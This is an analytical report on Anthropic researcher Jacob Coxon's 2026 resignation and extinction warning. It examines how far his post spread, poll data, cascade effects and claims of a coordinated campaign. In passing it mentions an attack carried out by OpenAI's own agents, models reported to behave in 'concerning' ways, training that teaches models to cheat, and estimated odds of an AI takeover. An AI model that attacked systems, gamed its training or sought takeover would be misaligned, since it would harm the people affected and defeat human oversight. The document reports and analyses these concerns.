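Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Coxon's complaint was that Anthropic's safety work could not keep up with the pressure to compete. Coxon did not accuse the company of faking that work. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had never personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals.

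Coxon's most repeated claim was that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also backed Coxon, and Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic employee, but *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Benton had left in late August. Benton and Coxon had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

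These endorsements make it hard to dismiss the claim as hype, but they support a weaker version of it. Hubinger was talking about ten years, and Coxon about roughly four. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030. The word "could" also fits both a 1% chance and a 90% chance. If many people at OpenAI have not taken in the danger, as Coxon wrote in the same thread, his claim can't be true of everyone who builds AI.

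Within about 48 hours of the post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the government and the companies to work together to limit the speed of AI development. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that he still planned to keep building. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of Armageddon irresponsible, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a broad slowdown.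 President Trump said the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president. China accused the American executives of fearmongering.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord deals with how companies check their own work, while Coxon had asked for an agreement on pace.

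The post probably affected when Amodei published, since he responded to Coxon by name, but it is less likely to have influenced what he proposed. His title echoes the July letter, which some of his co-founders had signed, and he might have written a similar essay that autumn anyway.

### Comparing the resignations

Other researchers had left the same companies with public warnings.

| Researcher | Company left | Date | Reported views |
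|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million by 10 September, 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon's post had roughly 100 times as many views as Sharma's. This is the fairest comparison, because both counts come from about two days after posting. paddo calculates that Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's, but it is unclear how long Leike's had been up when someone recorded its total. Geoffrey Hinton's warning has no comparable figure because he announced his departure from Google in a newspaper interview.

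The number of views can exceed the number of people who saw the post, because one person can view it several times. If people who saw it did so three times on average, 169 million views would mean about 56 million people, many of them outside the United States. Some commentators treated the two numbers as the same. Lichtenberg restates 100 million views as "over 100 million accounts", and Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, writes that more than a hundred million people read the post within a day.

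### Why this one spread

The posts differed more than Lichtenberg suggests. He thinks the argument was much the same each time and that the public had become readier to hear it. But Leike criticized one company's priorities, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was alarming but vague. Coxon said that AI might kill the reader within a few years and that the people making it knew this. He had also built models rather than studied their safety, so readers could not easily assume that his job was to worry about the risks.

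Recent incidents gave people a reason to take Coxon seriously. He cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot, and outside investigators had published a 91-page report on it two weeks before he posted. According to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), OpenAI announced in mid-September that it had found six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. The announcement came too late to explain the first 100 million views, but it may have kept the story in the news.

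Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Several pollsters found that majority opposition to them first appeared in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. People who object to noise and higher bills don't necessarily fear extinction, but they already distrusted AI companies, and politicians had a reason to be seen criticising the companies.

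AI safety groups also helped the thread spread. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) names three people who reposted it within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. The account had almost no followers, so this early help may have been essential. People with no obvious connection to the field soon joined in, including the billionaire investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the political commentator Krystal Ball, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026).

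The July letter helps test all three explanations. When it appeared, news of the Hugging Face attack was a week old, most Americans already opposed data centres, and Encode AI was helping to promote the letter. It had multiple signatories, many of them far more senior than Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg lists it among the earlier warnings that drew a smaller response. Incidents, distrust and organised support were therefore not enough by themselves. Coxon added a blunt claim, one person's story, and an interview in a national newspaper on the same evening.

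### Cascades

Lichtenberg also offers what he calls a less comfortable explanation, the availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it, which means others hear it more often too. For example, a woman might see the post and think little of it, then hear a senator mention it that evening and two friends the next day. By the weekend she finds the danger believable and brings it up at work, though she has learned nothing new about AI. The process works equally well for true and false claims, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

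In an information cascade, a related process, people copy others for sensible reasons. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning, and each person's own judgement is right 60% of the time. If the first two both endorse it, a third who privately doubts it has only her own judgement to set against theirs, and may reasonably go along. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand endorsements can reflect only two people's judgement. The first two will agree on the wrong answer 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and on the right one 36% of the time. If they disagree, the next pair starts over. The crowd therefore ends up wrong in 16 of every 52 cases, or about 31%, whereas a majority of a thousand people who judged separately would almost never be wrong.

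By this reasoning, reposts by strangers add little evidence. The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton add more because they had watched the work themselves. However, former colleagues and school friends are not fully independent either.

Cascades explain well how a small early advantage becomes a huge one, but they can be used to explain almost any success after the fact. To test the idea, researchers would need to know what people had already seen when they decided to repost. An availability cascade should also leave more people believing the claim, which pollsters can check.

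### A rise of three points

Reuters/Ipsos has asked Americans since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said so in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far.

The September poll covered 1,277 adults. If the August sample was about the same size, sampling error works out like this:

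1. For each poll, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of people. That gives 1.34 points for August and 1.36 for September.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(1.34² + 1.36²), or about 1.9 points.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points.

The three-point rise is smaller than the margin of error for the difference. If opinion had not changed, two polls like these would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. The figures are consistent with anything from a fall of just under one point to a rise of nearly seven. Reuters/Ipsos puts the September poll's own margin at 3 points, slightly more than the simple formula gives, which would raise the margin for the difference to about 4.2. Rounding adds further uncertainty, because the unrounded gap between 36% and 39% could be anywhere from two to four points.

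So sampling error could explain the whole rise, but opinion may still have changed. A real three-point rise would mean about eight million more American adults with a negative view, but the pollster would have needed around 4,000 people in each poll for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even polls that large could not have separated the effect of Coxon's post from the effects of Amodei's essay or OpenAI's new incidents, because they all came in the same two weeks.

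Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, also found little change since March, with 53% of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The Hugging Face attack, the July letter and Coxon's thread all came between the two polls. But a question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of extinction, since someone can find a chatbot useful every day and still worry about where the technology is heading.

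The choice of question makes a much bigger difference than anything that happened in September. The table also includes a survey from before the post, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

| Poll | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Other answers | Negative, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Impact on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% | 32% said equally positive and negative | 71% |
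| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Present impact on society | 39% | 11% | About half were unsure or did not answer | 78% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Harm or good in daily life | 53% | 34% | 13% gave no opinion | 61% |

Quinnipiac's figure is 14 points higher than the Reuters/Ipsos figure from the same month, a gap nearly five times as large as the rise from August to September. The last column, calculated from the others, ranks the polls in the opposite order. Reuters/Ipsos has the smallest negative share because half of its respondents took no side, but those who did were the most negative of all. A headline writer could use these polls to show either that most Americans think AI is harmful or that most don't.

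Answers about slowing down vary in the same way. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Quinnipiac offered four choices about pace, and 77% of respondents chose either slowing down (47%) or stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (30%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

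In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, the subject of Coxon's warning. When the same people had to choose, only 33% were more concerned about AI agents harming humanity by themselves, while 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do it. The second question made respondents rank their worries, as the 2025 message test did. It is unclear whether the post contributed to the 73% result, since 70% of voters had already agreed in 2023 that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

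In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If there was a cascade in September, there is much more evidence of it in what people paid attention to than in what they believed.

### The charge of a coordinated campaign

Critics soon claimed that effective altruists had staged the episode. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, makes the fullest case, pointing out that the Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared and that his account was less than a week old. Townhall, a conservative news site, adds that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The 14th person to repost the thread worked on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz also funds.

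Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. But when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, he answered, "Not at all". Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises an investigation by Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, which found that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him on media appearances. Pirate Wires had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after the post. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately replied to the publication's questions.

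There is therefore good evidence that Coxon had help with publicity, and his answer to Baier was misleading unless he meant only the decision to resign. Timing a newspaper interview to the minute also takes some planning. Such preparation is not unusual before a major announcement, and the firm's other clients have come from different camps, including both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

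There is much less evidence that anyone else caused the resignation. Goertzel, an AI researcher, describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who entered the industry and then waited for the right moment to act, though he accepts that the fear seems heartfelt. Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a circle of rationalists in London. But a former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety, and a friend had tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining because it could be dangerous. That would be odd for an infiltrator, and his history looks more like the slow path from teenage reading to action that others in the field have described.

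Money is an unconvincing motive too. Coxon said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Townhall quotes a commentator who thinks, based partly on a conference photograph, that he was there for less than two months, but either way he gave up the shares. He kept his OpenAI shares, and these would probably lose value if governments did what he asked.

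The Stanford Review's broadest claim is that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, the July letter and the resignation as parts of one plan. Its evidence is mostly jobs, donations, friendships, marriages and old forum accounts, and it wrongly says that Jaan Tallinn runs the Future of Life Institute. A small field with few funders would have such links whether or not its members had a plan. The links also can't explain the attack, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. There was organised campaigning at the time, but that doesn't show that the campaigners caused the events they took advantage of. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes one group, launched on 28 August, that was paying student organisers $2,000 a week.

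Coordination can make the people repeating a warning look more independent than they are, as payments to creators can, but it is not evidence for or against AI being dangerous.

### Bills, money and jobs by December

Two of the bills that people connect with the September alarm predate Coxon's post. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act the same day. The House of Representatives was then in recess until November, so quick legislation in response to Coxon had little chance.

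It is unclear whether the thread brought AI safety organisations more applicants or donors. Jen's LinkedIn post about careers in the field received 118,000 impressions and led to five known course applications. At that rate, the thread's 169 million views would have led to about 7,000 applications. But Jen was telling readers to consider a new career, while Coxon was addressing researchers already at the companies, and most of his readers did not have a job there from which to protest.

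One sum of money that can be traced to Coxon is his own. At a Stanford event on 9 November, a professor asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from his answer, in which he also agreed that they were "blood money". He changed his mind after widespread mockery, and Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, reports his promise to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, which he had not yet chosen. He was speaking on 19 November at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, on the day the company's shares began trading. Investors valued the company at about $1.27 trillion by the evening, so his warning had evidently not deterred them.

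More senior people were making similar arguments by then. Paul Christiano, who received $50,000 in the 2015 grants competition and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in November. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, and gives roughly even odds of an AI takeover if they build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He was speaking for himself, not the foundation. He relies on the Hugging Face attack and on evidence that training teaches models to cheat, both of which he could have cited even if Coxon had not resigned.

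Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two longtime critics of apocalyptic environmentalism, argues that dramatic warnings and the conspiracy theories about them have crowded out careful study of the risk. This is a new form of the distraction argument, in which the neglected subject is the danger itself. Far more people did talk about Coxon's seven posts than about the 91-page investigation of what the agents had done. But the investigators had finished their report before Coxon posted, and his thread mentioned the attack to people who would not have opened the report.

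Coxon now plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on forecasting. He told AFP that he would ideally do safety research, but that there wasn't enough time and only political action would slow the companies down. Ten days earlier, at Stanford, he had said he was not sure that leaving was right, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.
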